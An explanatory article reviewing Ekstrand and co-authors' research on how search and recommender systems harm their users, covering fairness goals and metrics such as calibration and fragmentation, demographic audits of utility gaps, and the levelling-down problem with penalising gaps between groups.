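# Michael Ekstrand and co-authors on how search and recommender systems harm the people who use them

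## What do Ekstrand and his co-authors argue?

Information retrieval (IR) is the part of computer science that deals with finding items for people in large collections. Its best-known products are search engines, which answer typed queries, and recommender systems, which suggest items such as songs based mostly on what a person has played, watched or bought before. In *Not Just Algorithms*, Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) ask how these systems affect the people who use them and how to reduce the harm. Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University and Maria Soledad Pera of Delft University of Technology are academics. The other two authors, Lex Beattie and Henriette Cramer, worked at Spotify, which runs a large recommender system.

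One of their examples is a child who types "Sven movie" into a search engine. The child probably wants Disney's *Frozen*, which has a reindeer named Sven, but the engine may treat "sven" as a misspelling of "seven" and return *Se7en*, an R-rated film about a series of gruesome killings. The example comes from a 2018 paper on suggesting queries to children, which Pera wrote with Ion Madrazo Azpiazu, Nevena Dragovic and Oghenemaro Anuyah. Ekstrand and his co-authors use it to argue that an engine trained mainly on adults' searches and clicks may not be as useful to everyone else.

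Researchers call the child a consumer, someone who uses an IR system to find information, media, products or opportunities. The studio that made *Frozen* is a provider, because its film is one of the items the system can show. The child has an information need, and the results have utility to the extent that they meet it. Nobody can observe utility directly, so researchers usually estimate it from clicks, ratings or how high the relevant items rank.

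The utility for this child is close to zero. An adult who typed the same words might well have wanted the thriller, and if the pattern holds across many queries, the engine works better for adults than for children. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) call this disparate effectiveness. It is one of the problems in consumer fairness, the aim of treating different consumers, or groups of them, fairly in the quality and character of what they get.

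But poor utility is only one of two problems with the search for Sven. The child does not find the film and also lands on a page about a serial killer. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. An engine that hid every adult film from children would keep *Se7en* out of this child's results but might still fail to return *Frozen*.

### Goal, measure, intervention

In their 2024 paper, Ekstrand and his co-authors argue that anyone who wants to change a system's impact on consumers, meaning any good or bad effect on them, should first settle on a goal and then find a measure that captures it. Only then should they choose an intervention, which must suit the goal, the measure and the setting in which the system operates. The authors borrow the word "intervention" from public health, behavioural health and education, and use it to mean any action that modifies a system or its environment to relieve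 a problem or strengthen a good effect.

For each of the three choices, they provide what they call a map, in practice an annotated catalogue of earlier research. The map of goals includes helping people discover things, making a system usable for children or disabled people, and keeping harmful content away from users. The map of operationalisations covers ways to turn a goal stated in words into something observable and measurable, such as the gap in utility between two groups. The map of interventions covers changes to the system itself, to how an organisation builds and checks it, and to the market around it.

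Ekstrand and his co-authors do not apply these steps to the Sven example, but it is easy to do so. A team that defines the harm as "children do not find what they are looking for" will count children's successful searches, and may build a better spelling corrector. A team that defines it as "children see results meant for adults" will count adult titles on children's result pages, and may build a filter or a separate service. The same query prompted both projects, but they have little else in common. A team that started from its favourite technique could spend a year on one problem while believing it had dealt with the other.

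Ekstrand and colleagues argue that researchers mostly do not follow this advice, though it sounds obvious. People who study fairness tend to work on algorithms, with some attention to evaluation, while people who study particular groups of users tend to work on the interface. Few of them compare the strengths of different kinds of intervention or ask which kind suits which impact. Ekstrand and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Yashar Deldjoo and colleagues, who observed that fairness researchers typically assume that a clear definition of fairness is already available. Researchers who assume this skip the step of choosing a goal and go straight to designing an algorithm that scores well on a given metric. The 2024 paper includes no count of studies, so its criticism is based on that review and on its authors' knowledge of the field.

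Ekstrand and his co-authors object to settling on one approach, such as adjusting a dataset or adding a term to a model's training objective, before asking whether a change elsewhere would help more. They grant that a single approach will sometimes be enough. They also describe many algorithmic remedies and call some promising, though the title could be misread as rejecting them.

Ekstrand and colleagues advise that a remedy should fit its setting, which is probably the least familiar part of their advice for anyone trained to compare algorithms on a benchmark. A remedy that is right in one place can be wrong in another, depending on the regulations that apply, the cost of producing and consuming the items, a company's contracts, its existing staff and infrastructure, and the kind of impact at stake. They add that a strategy that builds on what an organisation already has or does can be much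 more effective than one that starts from nothing.

### What "sociotechnical" adds

Ekstrand and his co-authors call this wider view "sociotechnical", meaning that it covers the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and markets around it. A diagram early in the paper places the components of a typical IR system in that context. The authors treat each component as something people can adjust when they find an impact unfair, illegal or at odds with the goals of society or the business. They add that institutions and procedures are also places to intervene.

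The 2022 monograph describes how search and recommender systems work. The software builds one representation of the items in its collection and another of the user and the user's need. It retrieves items that seem to match, displays them, and records what the user does next. Those records inform both later retrieval and the evaluation of the system.

The Sven failure involves nearly every part of this chain and much outside it, though a purely technical description would cover only the misread query. Ekstrand and his co-authors argue that the engine misreads what the user needs because it learned mostly from adults' behaviour. An evaluation that averages over all users can hide the error if few of them are children. Managers who see only the average have little reason to assign engineers to the problem, and a family that wants something better may find that no company sells it.

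The surroundings matter even more in advertising. Both the monograph and the 2024 paper cite a 2019 study of Facebook by Muhammad Ali and colleagues, which found that the platform could show an advertisement for a well-paid job unevenly across genders even when the advertiser wanted to reach people of all genders and set up the campaign accordingly. The platform's predictions of relevance combined with the dynamics of the advertising market to skew the audience, so the relevance model alone does not explain the outcome.

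### From fairness to impact

Ekstrand reached this position over about two years. The 2022 monograph surveys research on fairness towards consumers, providers, and "subjects", the people whom the retrieved items are about. Ekstrand, then at Boise State University, wrote it with Anubrata Das, Robin Burke and Fernando Diaz. They organized it by type of problem rather than type of technique because they believed metrics and remedies are best developed for a specific, well-defined problem. Their closing advice to researchers begins with what became the first two steps of the 2024 argument: define the goal, including the harm to avoid and the legal or ethical basis for calling it a harm, and then select a metric that plausibly captures that goal.

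In their monograph, Ekstrand and his co-authors give their best reason for studying each kind of unfairness in its particular setting. Following Selbst and colleagues (2019), they warn against "abstraction traps". Computer scientists like to look for a general form that many problems share, and sexism and anti-Black racism can both look like instances of unfairness to a group. But different legal and social processes have sustained each, and the same prejudice can work differently in different countries. A remedy that succeeds against one may therefore fail against another, and researchers have to check it again in each new setting. They also advise caution about algorithms that simply reduce differences in quality between groups, an objection they repeat in the later papers.

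Ekstrand and Pera (2022) then extended the monograph's advice to remedies in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, a short position paper for FAccTRec, a workshop on responsible recommendation. They mainly argue that where and how to intervene should match the specific fairness objective and the details of the application, the domain and the users. They wanted researchers to choose interventions because they are appropriate, "not just convenient or familiar". The paper lists objectives and strategies. It covers only recommender systems and only fairness to consumers, and it does not separately discuss how to get from an objective to a measurement.

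The conclusion of the 2024 paper repeats that proposition almost word for word, and the few differences reflect most of what had changed. The "fairness objective" is now an "impact objective". The conclusion also covers where to measure as well as where to intervene, includes the market among the details that matter, and adds the question of who makes these decisions.

The move from fairness to impact is the largest of these changes. A complaint about fairness is usually that one person or group gets something worse than another, but many harms involve no such comparison. A shop that keeps recommending baby products to a customer who has lost a pregnancy hurts that customer, however it treats everyone else. The monograph expressly set aside harms that were not about fairness, such as the spread of disinformation. By 2024, the map of goals covered disinformation, self-harm advocacy and the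 possible manipulation of political beliefs. The scope also widened from recommender systems to IR systems in general, which is why one of the examples is a search engine's spelling mistake.

Judging by the reference list of *Not Just Algorithms*, the new material on measurement and on organisations seems to owe a good deal to the two authors from Spotify. The paper's term for refining a broad goal into a measurement, "scoping", comes from a 2022 paper by Beattie, Taber and Cramer on the difficulty of putting fairness research into practice. Its guidance on choosing fairness metrics draws on a 2023 study by Smith, Beattie and Cramer of how practitioners choose them. Cramer also co-wrote, with Rakova, Yang and Chowdhury, the 2020 study of organisations that underlies the passage on how companies take up such work. The position paper had only two paragraphs on organisational change, one on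 audits and one on engineering priorities.

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that the people a recommender system affects should be full partners in designing it.

### Status and reception

The four authors presented *Not Just Algorithms* at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in Glasgow in March 2024. It is a conceptual review that takes its examples from other people's research and from companies' products. They ran no experiment, collected no new data, and describe no team that worked through all three maps and served its users better as a result. They call the maps non-exhaustive and say that the catalogue of goals is meant to broaden readers' thinking about what a goal could mean in practice, not to be a strict taxonomy.

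They also acknowledge the largest gap, which is that researchers still need to find out how to select effective interventions and when a given one is appropriate. Ekstrand and Pera asked for the same guidance in 2022, in much the same words. The 2024 paper therefore gives practitioners a broad set of options and a list of things to weigh, but no tested rule for choosing among them.

The paper has received modest attention so far. In June 2026 it had two citations in Scopus, a large index of academic literature, according to Drexel University's record, and 234 downloads from Delft's repository. Scopus does not cover all scholarly writing, so the true number of citations may be higher. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the paper.

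Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, cite it in passing as one of four works supporting their remark that IR researchers have given relatively little ethical thought to how search engines affect users and society. They ask what makes a search engine good and answer with a scheme adapted from medical ethics, in which an engine may behave like a customer servant, a librarian, a journalist or a teacher. Given the child's query, a customer servant would return whatever matches the words as typed, while a librarian would try to work out what the child meant.

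## How does a concern about harm become something measurable?

Search engines log queries, results and clicks, but not harm, so someone has to decide which of these records bear on the harm in question. Ekstrand and colleagues make that decision in the first two steps, the goal and the measure.

### Naming the goal

The first goal in their catalogue, utility, is vaguer than it sounds. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search for "orange", which could mean the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family or a river in Namibia. A team could put the most likely meaning first or try to cover all five. Both approaches would count as pursuing utility, but they would produce quite different result pages.

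In practice, people need to be able to access and use a system before it can be useful to them. A blind person gets little from a website that doesn't work with a screen reader, however good its ranking. Ekstrand and Pera listed equity of usability as a separate objective in 2022.

Goals about representation concern how a system depicts people, including its users. A music service might guess a woman's taste from her gender even though it has her listening history, or it might address a user as the wrong gender. A system can also misrepresent the wider world. If a search for the best athletes of the century returns few women, the reader gets a wrong idea of sport.

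The catalogue covers protection from harmful content, such as self-harm advocacy, and effects on society. For instance, researchers have worried that personalised news confines people to separate parts of the available information. They still disagree about polarisation, and their findings vary by setting.

Solon Barocas and colleagues divide harms in another way, into harms of allocation and harms of representation. A harm of allocation withholds an opportunity or a resource, including good service or good information, while a harm of representation reinforces a stigma or a stereotype. The uneven delivery of job advertisements on Facebook was a harm of allocation. The list of athletes misrepresents women to the reader, but it also deprives the missing athletes of attention, which is a resource. One page of results can therefore do both kinds of harm, and a number computed from it may not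 show which one its designers meant to measure. Ekstrand and colleagues repeat Katzman and colleagues' advice to state the harm explicitly.

In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications and criticized the use of ready-made definitions of fairness. Most of the papers did not make clear what moral claim they rested on or who was making it. Many gave no sign that anyone outside computer science was debating the problem they studied, such as whether it is fair to recommend niche films.

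Deldjoo and colleagues also discuss a shop that recommends whatever earns it the most money. The real wrong may be that the shop lets customers believe the recommendations are tailored to their needs, though customers may describe the problem as unfairness. A fairness metric could miss this, and a plain label on the page might help more than a new ranking.

### Three choices that narrow the measure

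Once a team has a goal, it has to decide whose experience to measure. If it cares about individuals, it checks whether similar people get similar results. If it cares about groups, Ekstrand and colleagues want it to specify whether they are binary (children and adults), multi-category (five age bands) or intersectional (girls under ten who are still learning the language). With two groups, the team can subtract one average from the other. Five age bands give ten such differences, and the team has to decide how to combine them. Intersectional groups have fewer people in each, so their averages are less reliable.

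The team must also choose which component of the system to measure. A large recommender usually works in stages. A candidate generator picks a manageable number of items from the whole collection, and a ranking model puts them in order. If a child never gets *Frozen* because the candidate generator doesn't pick it, improving the ranking model can't help, and a team that measured only the ranking would have its engineers work on the wrong component. Ekstrand and colleagues think it is always important to measure the system from end to end, and often useful to measure the stages too.

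The last step is to define the exact objective, because "utility for consumers" is still too vague to compute. It could mean distributing utility according to people's merit or need, or equally between groups (which has its own problems), and these require different formulas. Ekstrand and Pera add that what counts as a good recommendation may differ between groups. If children click for different reasons than adults do, a click rate does not measure the same thing for both.

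### A decision tree for practitioners

Much of this scheme comes from research at Spotify that began with an objection by Smith and Beattie (2022). In *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, they argued that academics had produced dozens of fairness metrics but little help in choosing between them. They were especially concerned with construct validity, meaning whether a metric measures the idea it stands for. Pedro Saleiro and colleagues had already built a decision tree for choosing metrics, but it assumed some knowledge of policy jargon and dealt with yes-or-no classification, whereas recommendations come as lists, and there is rarely a correct list to compare them with.

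Smith, Beattie and Cramer wrote *Scoping fairness objectives and identifying fairness metrics for recommender systems* (2023) to give practitioners more support. They collected 42 papers and kept the 24 that introduced a new fairness metric and made assumptions a large company could meet. Fourteen of these dealt with providers, nine with consumers and one with both. Jessie Smith describes the study at length in a doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025).

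They arranged the metrics in a tree that splits first between consumers and providers, then between individuals and groups. For groups of providers, it splits again between poor representation among the items and low positions in the ranking. Each path ends in a family of metrics. The consumer side has five families: matching a person's previous interests, distributing utility by merit or need, distributing it equally between groups, keeping error rates similar between groups, and keeping recommendations unrelated to group identity.

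The researchers tried the tree in 15 interviews with people who worked on recommendation at Spotify, mostly in machine learning and data science, and revised it five times along the way. Each participant brought a possible harm from a system they knew and tried to use the tree to find a metric for it. Four of them called the choice between individuals and groups one of the easiest, but all four picked the option that seemed to fit their own problem less well. One wanted to know whether the system stereotyped providers from different countries, which is a question about groups, but chose individual fairness.

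Another participant favored "utility" because the word already appeared in business goals and would make it easier to persuade a product manager. Smith does not dismiss this reasoning. A technically correct metric is unlikely to change colleagues' decisions if they cannot understand it.

Several metrics often suited the same problem equally well, so the tree narrows the options but often leaves more than one. All the participants came from one company, and Smith calls the tree a starting point for further research and design. The study did not compare teams that used the tree with teams that did not, so it provides little evidence about whether the tree leads to better measurement. It provides good evidence that the choices are hard, even for professionals who build these systems.

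### Matching a user's history

Calibration is an example of how much a team still has to decide after settling on a goal. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, proposed that a recommendation list should reflect a user's interests in the same proportions as the user's history. Ekstrand and colleagues present calibration as a way to measure whether a system represents its users fairly.

Steck, who worked at Netflix, used a thought experiment to explain why systems trained for accuracy fall short of this. Suppose that 70% of the films a person has watched are dramas and 30% are comedies, and the system knows nothing else. The most accurate guess for every slot is a drama, which will be right 70% of the time. Picking genres at random in those proportions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system trained for accuracy therefore recommends only dramas, even though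 the person also likes comedies.

Real systems know more than this, so suppose the list is 90% drama and 10% comedy. Steck measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. For each genre, one divides its share of the history by its share of the list, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by the share of the history. The divergence is the sum:

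0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.154 nats

A perfect match scores 0. Swapping the history and the list in the formula gives about 0.116, so the order matters. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, here 80% and 20%, and taking the mean of the two KL divergences. The result is about 0.032 in either order.

The table below compares three lists with the same 70/30 history. The measures use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

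| List shown (drama / comedy) | KL, history to list | KL, list to history | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.154 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.021 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.357 | 0.117 |

The lists in the top two rows both miss the user's proportions by 20 points, but the one that underrepresents comedy scores almost twice as badly when measured from history to list. Steck wanted a measure with this property to protect users' lesser interests. Showing a genre 1% of the time when the user plays it 2% of the time counts as a bigger error than showing it 49% of the time instead of 50%.

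Steck avoided the infinite score by mixing 1% of the history into the list's distribution before the calculation, which lowers the all-drama list's score to about 1.13. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite without this adjustment, and *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) uses it partly for that reason.

Ekstrand and colleagues suggest plain KL divergence for judging the whole pool of content that a system serves, and a normalised version for the ranking stage because it takes position into account. For teams that want one measure for both evaluation and optimisation, they lean towards Jensen–Shannon because it is symmetric. These are reasonable defaults, but the division between the measures is less strict than Ekstrand and colleagues suggest. Steck's formula can already give more weight to films near the top of the list, and Steck used plain KL divergence in the rule that re-ranks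 the list.

### Measuring what readers have in common

Calibration is measured for one user at a time, but many worries about news and democracy concern what people see in common. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried to measure this as "fragmentation", the extent to which a recommender shows different users different news stories. They define a story as a chain of articles about the same event, so two people who read different articles about the same flood still share a story.

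The first task is to group articles into stories, by hand or with software that clusters similar texts. The next is to compare the stories that two users get. For a similar purpose, earlier researchers had used the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of items that two lists order differently. Vrijenhoek and colleagues rejected it because it does not suit lists with few items in common and gives a disagreement at the top no more weight than one at the bottom.

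They turned to rank-biased overlap. This measure goes down both lists one place at a time and records what share of the items so far appear in both. It then averages those shares, with weights that shrink by a constant factor s at each place. If s is 0.5, the first place carries half the total weight and the second a quarter. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Since fragmentation ought to rise as overlap falls, they subtracted the result from one:

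fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × (A₁ + sA₂ + s²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the overlap in the first place, A₂ is the overlap in the first two places, and so on. The system's score is the average over all pairs of users. A service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs, so in practice it would have to use a sample of them.

Ekstrand and colleagues present this as a model for adapting a metric to a goal and documenting the reasons. They mention only that Kendall tau ignores rank, and infer that it would suit candidate pools better than final lists. That inference is doubtful, because two readers' pools may also have little in common.

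The score also depends on how the software groups articles. If it splits coverage of one flood into two stories, readers will look more divided than they are. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) deals with this grouping step.

An editor could not decide what to do from a score alone, even a perfect one. High fragmentation is acceptable in a liberal theory of democracy, which values each citizen's freedom to specialise. Participatory and deliberative theories favour a common public sphere, so they call for low fragmentation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of theory to the media company. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses a later version of these metrics, likewise states that no score is inherently good or bad.

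### When two measures of fairness conflict

Calibration uses a person's history as the standard, but that history may result from unfair treatment. Suppose a job site has mostly shown women lower-paid jobs. Women will have clicked on some of them because those were the jobs they saw. A calibrated system would keep recommending such jobs in the same proportion, and its divergence would be zero, the best possible score, even though the stereotype remained.

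Steck acknowledged a milder form of this problem, which is that calibration alone does not help a user out of a filter bubble. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on the technique, adds that a user's old preferences may no longer hold. Calibration can even reduce variety for someone who has only watched one kind of film.

Recommendation independence would address the problem on the job site. As Ekstrand and Pera describe this goal, a user's chance of getting a particular item should not depend on gender or another protected status. But in a simplified example, every woman on a film service has watched 70% drama and 30% comedy, and every man the reverse. Independence requires both groups to get the same mix. If that mix is half and half, everyone's KL score rises from 0 to 0.082. If the histories reflect real tastes, everyone also gets a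 less useful list. No list can satisfy both objectives here, although both count as consumer fairness in the tree from Spotify.

Which one to prefer depends on why the histories differ, and neither formula includes that information. The case for independence is strong for jobs, where there is a long record of discrimination, and much weaker for comedies.

Steck offered a compromise, though its purpose was diversity. The target can blend the user's own history with a general distribution that is the same for everybody. Somebody has to choose how much weight the general distribution gets, and the more it gets, the less the target genres can differ between women and men.

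Smith later interviewed 21 experts on fairness in machine learning, and some had doubts about measuring fairness. One worried that teams "chase this number" without asking whether it reflects the main problem with their system. Another thought that mathematical definitions sacrifice realism but valued them because they let people compare systems.

### Systems with no single use

So far, we have assumed that the team knows what its system is for. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024), Anthis, Lum, Ekstrand and two co-authors argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked whether each established definition of fairness could apply to a model that people use for almost anything.

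Measuring group fairness requires a defined population. Researchers usually test a tool for predicting reoffending on people in one jurisdiction, and do not expect the result to hold elsewhere. An LLM has no comparable population, because its users and their tasks vary enormously and its training text is not a database of people who could be sorted into groups.

How a model should treat a sensitive attribute also depends on the task. A lender may want to exclude gender from a decision. Someone who wants help with an email about a situation at work may need the model to understand the gender dynamics, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing gender from the model to suit the lender would make it less useful for the other tasks. Anthis and colleagues thought it was infeasible, with the methods they knew, to remove gender only when a task calls for it.

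Developers also cannot assume that a whole system is fair because they have certified its parts. A chatbot may pass its text to a separate model that draws pictures, and the combination may not satisfy a guarantee of fairness even if each model does by itself.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument, because Anthis and colleagues did not develop it mathematically and accept that a new framework might overcome the obstacles. They also leave open how far a model could partly satisfy a fairness metric. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, tied to real uses and their associated harms, and they want developers to share data on how people use their models.

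The choices above therefore have to be made again for each product. A streaming company that uses an LLM to recommend films knows roughly who its customers are and what they want, so it can name a harm and pick a measure as it would for any other recommender. The company that trained the model cannot do this once for everyone who builds on it.

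## Why not train the system to serve every group equally well?

Suppose a team measures utility for each group and finds that its system works worse for children than for adults. The obvious response for machine-learning engineers is to penalise the gap during training. A model learns by minimising a measure of its errors, and engineers can add a term to that measure, called a regulariser, that increases with the gap between groups. Ekstrand and his co-authors advise caution about this remedy, partly because a gap can have several causes.

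### Two audits

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) averaged recommendation scores separately by gender and by age, rather than over all users together. It used MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and two sets of listening records from the music site Last.FM. The tests were offline, meaning that researchers hid part of each person's history and checked whether the system recommended the hidden items. The score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when those items appear nearer the top of the list.

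The scores of women and men differed significantly, as did those of some age groups, but the larger group did not always do better. The system has more to work with when someone has rated many films, so the researchers tested whether the size of people's histories explained the gaps, and found that it did not. When they discarded training records at random until both genders were equally represented, the gaps between women and men shrank substantially. In their monograph, Ekstrand and colleagues treat discarding records as a way to narrow down the cause. They do not necessarily recommend it as a solution, because it throws away good data.

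*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) repeated the study and found lower utility for women and older users, and higher utility for people from countries with more users in the data. It also found that a person's total usage strongly predicted how good their recommendations were, and that usage differed between groups. This is in slight tension with the 2018 result on the size of histories, but both can be true, because a factor can matter a great deal to individuals and still leave most of the gap between groups unexplained.

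An earlier audit had far more data. Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, studied two weeks of logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing, covering 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users. They estimated satisfaction in four ways: a model's score for success and effort, how often people rephrased a query, how many results they clicked, and on how many of those they stayed for more than 30 seconds. Older users came out ahead on all four. Women and men did not appear to differ. (The monograph reports a gender gap here too, but that is a mistake.)

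The age groups also searched for different things. About 30% of older users issued navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular website, compared with 13% of younger users. Younger users were more likely to type rare queries. Most of the age gap disappeared when Mehrotra and colleagues compared only navigational queries that every group had issued at least ten times, and only cases where people had seen the same results and ended their search on the same one.

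Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that younger users were less satisfied because their queries were harder to answer. The matched comparison is weak evidence for this, though the conclusion may well be right. The comparison covers 1.2 million page views, less than 4% of the total, and leaves out everyone who gave up or settled for a different result, the people most likely to have been badly served. The monograph acknowledges part of this problem when it says that matching will hide the unfairness if it lies mainly in queries that researchers cannot match. A child's search for "Sven movie", for example, would have been left out because it is not a navigational query.

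Mehrotra and colleagues used two other methods that kept more kinds of query in the analysis. With a statistical model that adjusted for each query's topic and difficulty, they still found a small advantage for older users, which on one measure was larger for hard queries. They also compared pairs of people who had typed the same query and estimated the chance that one was more satisfied than the other. That chance was between 44% and 56% for every pairing of age groups.

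A competing search engine showed the same slight tilt towards older users, so the researchers suspected that it came from differences between the users and not from the engines. Older people may, for example, read more slowly and so stay on a page for 30 seconds without liking it any better.

### Why the cause matters

Ekstrand and colleagues list four possible causes of disparate effectiveness in their monograph. One is that the measure may not mean the same thing for both groups, as with slow reading. The remedy in that case is a better measure. A regulariser would make search worse for older people to close a gap that exists only in the logs.

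A group may also supply too little training data for the system to learn what its members want. In that case, collecting more data from the group or giving its existing records more weight helps.

More data may not be enough if the groups judge items differently. An adult might want the most detailed article on volcanoes, while a child needs one that is easy to read. A model that applies a single standard of relevance will mostly learn the adult's. Engineers may have to build a separate model or give the existing one information about who is searching.

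Finally, something may keep users from finding what they need, as the spelling corrector did in the search for Sven. Engineers who find out which queries cause trouble can work on those queries directly.

A regulariser penalises the gap in scores between groups, regardless of its cause. Training might fix the underlying problem, but it can also narrow the gap by lowering the better-served group's score, which is often easier.

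A group's average utility does not show which of its members need help. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, want researchers to report how utility is spread within groups as well as between them. Suppose children average a utility of 0.40 on each of two film services. On one service every child gets 0.40, while on the other half of them get 0.80 and the rest get nothing. If adults also average 0.40 on both, neither service has a gap between the two groups' averages, though the second fails half of its children.

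An upgrade that raises the average may likewise have helped most people a little, or helped a few people a lot and made results worse for everyone else. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz mention a chart by Wang and colleagues that shows how performance improves or declines across users or queries. They acknowledge that such reports take more care to interpret than a single average, which researchers can use to rank systems.

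### Closing a gap by making things worse

The main argument against penalizing a system for the gap in quality between groups would hold even if a team had measured that gap perfectly. Economists call a good subtractable, or rivalrous, if one person's use leaves less for others. The top place in a search ranking is subtractable for providers, because only one item can have it. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that good results are usually not subtractable for consumers. An adult who gets excellent film recommendations takes nothing away from a child, and making the adult's recommendations worse would not improve the child's. Ekstrand and colleagues think that making them worse for the sake of fairness is itself arguably unfair. Philosophers call a similar complaint about equality the levelling-down objection.

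A penalty on the gap between groups ignores this. In an invented example with equal numbers of adults and children, utility starts at 0.40 for adults and 0.20 for children.

| Change | Adults | Children | Gap | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −2.53 |
| Level down | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −3.07 |
| Help children | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.14 | −2.26 |
| Double adults' utility | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.83 |
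| Double children's utility | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −1.83 |
| Help adults, hurt children | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −2.45 |

Levelling down almost eliminates the gap, but adults lose 0.18 and children gain only 0.01. Helping the children directly gives them six times as much and leaves the adults no worse off. A team that looked only at the gap would still choose to level down.

Following Wang and Joachims, Ekstrand and Pera suggest measuring total benefit in a way that does not set users against each other. One version adds up the natural logarithms of the groups' utilities, and a higher sum is better. For the starting position, the sum is ln 0.40 + ln 0.20, or about −2.53. It falls if the team levels down and rises if the team helps the children, so in this case the measure ranks the options sensibly.

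Using logarithms also gives more weight to gains for people who have less. An extra 0.10 raises the sum by 0.41 if it goes to the children, but by only 0.22 if it goes to the adults.

But the sum depends on proportional gains, so doubling the adults' utility raises it as much as doubling the children's, although the first leaves a gap of 0.60 and the second leaves none. In the last row of the table, the sum goes up even though the children lose a tenth of their already low utility, because the adults gain a fifth. A team that wants to protect children would need an extra rule, such as a minimum for each group or a ban on changes that worsen results for the worse-served group.

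The monograph discusses judging a system by its worst performance, but that measure is not sufficient by itself. By that standard, levelling down is an improvement, because the lowest utility rises from 0.20 to 0.21. It seems safest to report every group's utility before and after a change, so that anybody can see who gained and who lost.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

Ekstrand and Pera limit their claim to "most domains", and there are exceptions. If a job site recommends the same vacancy to a thousand more people, each applicant's chances fall. A dating service cannot usefully send everyone to the same person, and a restaurant with ten tables suits only so many people on a Saturday night. In these cases, improving one group's recommendations can harm another group, so a fair division makes more sense as a goal.

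Competition can also arise from what people do with the results. Two students can read the same excellent revision guide without using it up. But if they are applying for the same university place and only one of them finds the guide, the other is worse off.

The argument is weakest when applied to the work of improving a system. Engineers who spend a month on children's spelling cannot spend that month on adults' queries. Ekstrand and colleagues assume such a choice themselves when they recommend that a company prioritize the queries of badly served groups over work that mostly benefits people who already get the best results. Nobody's current results get worse, but some people wait longer for an improvement. So a company still has to decide how to divide its effort fairly, even if it never trades one user's results against another's.

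A single shared model can create a similar conflict. If it applies one standard of relevance to everyone, moving that standard towards children moves it away from adults. Because this conflict comes from the design, a team may be able to avoid it by building a model that treats the two groups differently.

### What algorithmic remedies have achieved

Ekstrand and Pera approve of some algorithmic remedies, such as training a model so that its internal description of a user does not reveal the user's gender, because this fits the goal of avoiding stereotypes. They object to methods that minimise differences in utility between groups, and cite a 2021 paper by Yunqi Li and colleagues in which the majority group sometimes lost a significant amount of utility.

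Li and colleagues divided Amazon customers into more and less active users. They re-ranked each person's recommendations to keep overall utility as high as possible while limiting the difference between the two groups. In their own tests, this narrowed the gap significantly and raised overall utility. Overall utility can rise while one group loses, so this result is compatible with what Ekstrand and Pera report.

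Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) compared such remedies under the same conditions in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*. They found 15 in recent conferences and journals but could get only eight to work. They tested these on MovieLens 1M and a small Last.FM data set, grouping users by gender and age. Most of the remedies hardly changed overall utility, and often they hardly changed the gap between groups either.

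The smaller group did not always get worse results. Men were the majority in both the film and music data sets, and they got better film recommendations than women but worse music recommendations.

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues retested several of the remedies in a follow-up, *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation* (2023). Both papers give the overall score and the gap between groups, so we can work out roughly how each group fared. Men make up 71.7% of the MovieLens users, so their average is the overall score plus 0.283 times the gap, and the women's average is the overall score minus 0.717 times the gap.

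| Remedy on MovieLens | Men's nDCG | Women's nDCG | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalising the training data (2022) | 0.151 → 0.142 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.038 → 0.030 |
| Li's re-ranking (2022) | 0.117 → 0.116 | 0.101 → 0.103 | 0.016 → 0.013 |
| Li's re-ranking (2023) | 0.117 → 0.051 | 0.100 → 0.050 | 0.017 → 0.001 |

The first row shows the resampling method from the 2018 audit, applied to a recommender that looks for items similar to those a person already liked. It closed about a fifth of the gap by making the men's recommendations worse, while the women's stayed practically the same. Boratto and colleagues nevertheless judged that this method had the best overall balance between fairness and utility, since it reduced gaps while barely lowering average utility.

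Li's re-ranking did slightly better in 2022, when women gained a little and men lost almost nothing. In the 2023 test it nearly eliminated the gap but roughly halved the quality of everybody's recommendations, leaving women far worse off than before. Ekstrand and his co-authors warn of this danger. Both tests used the same data set and underlying recommender, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the method.

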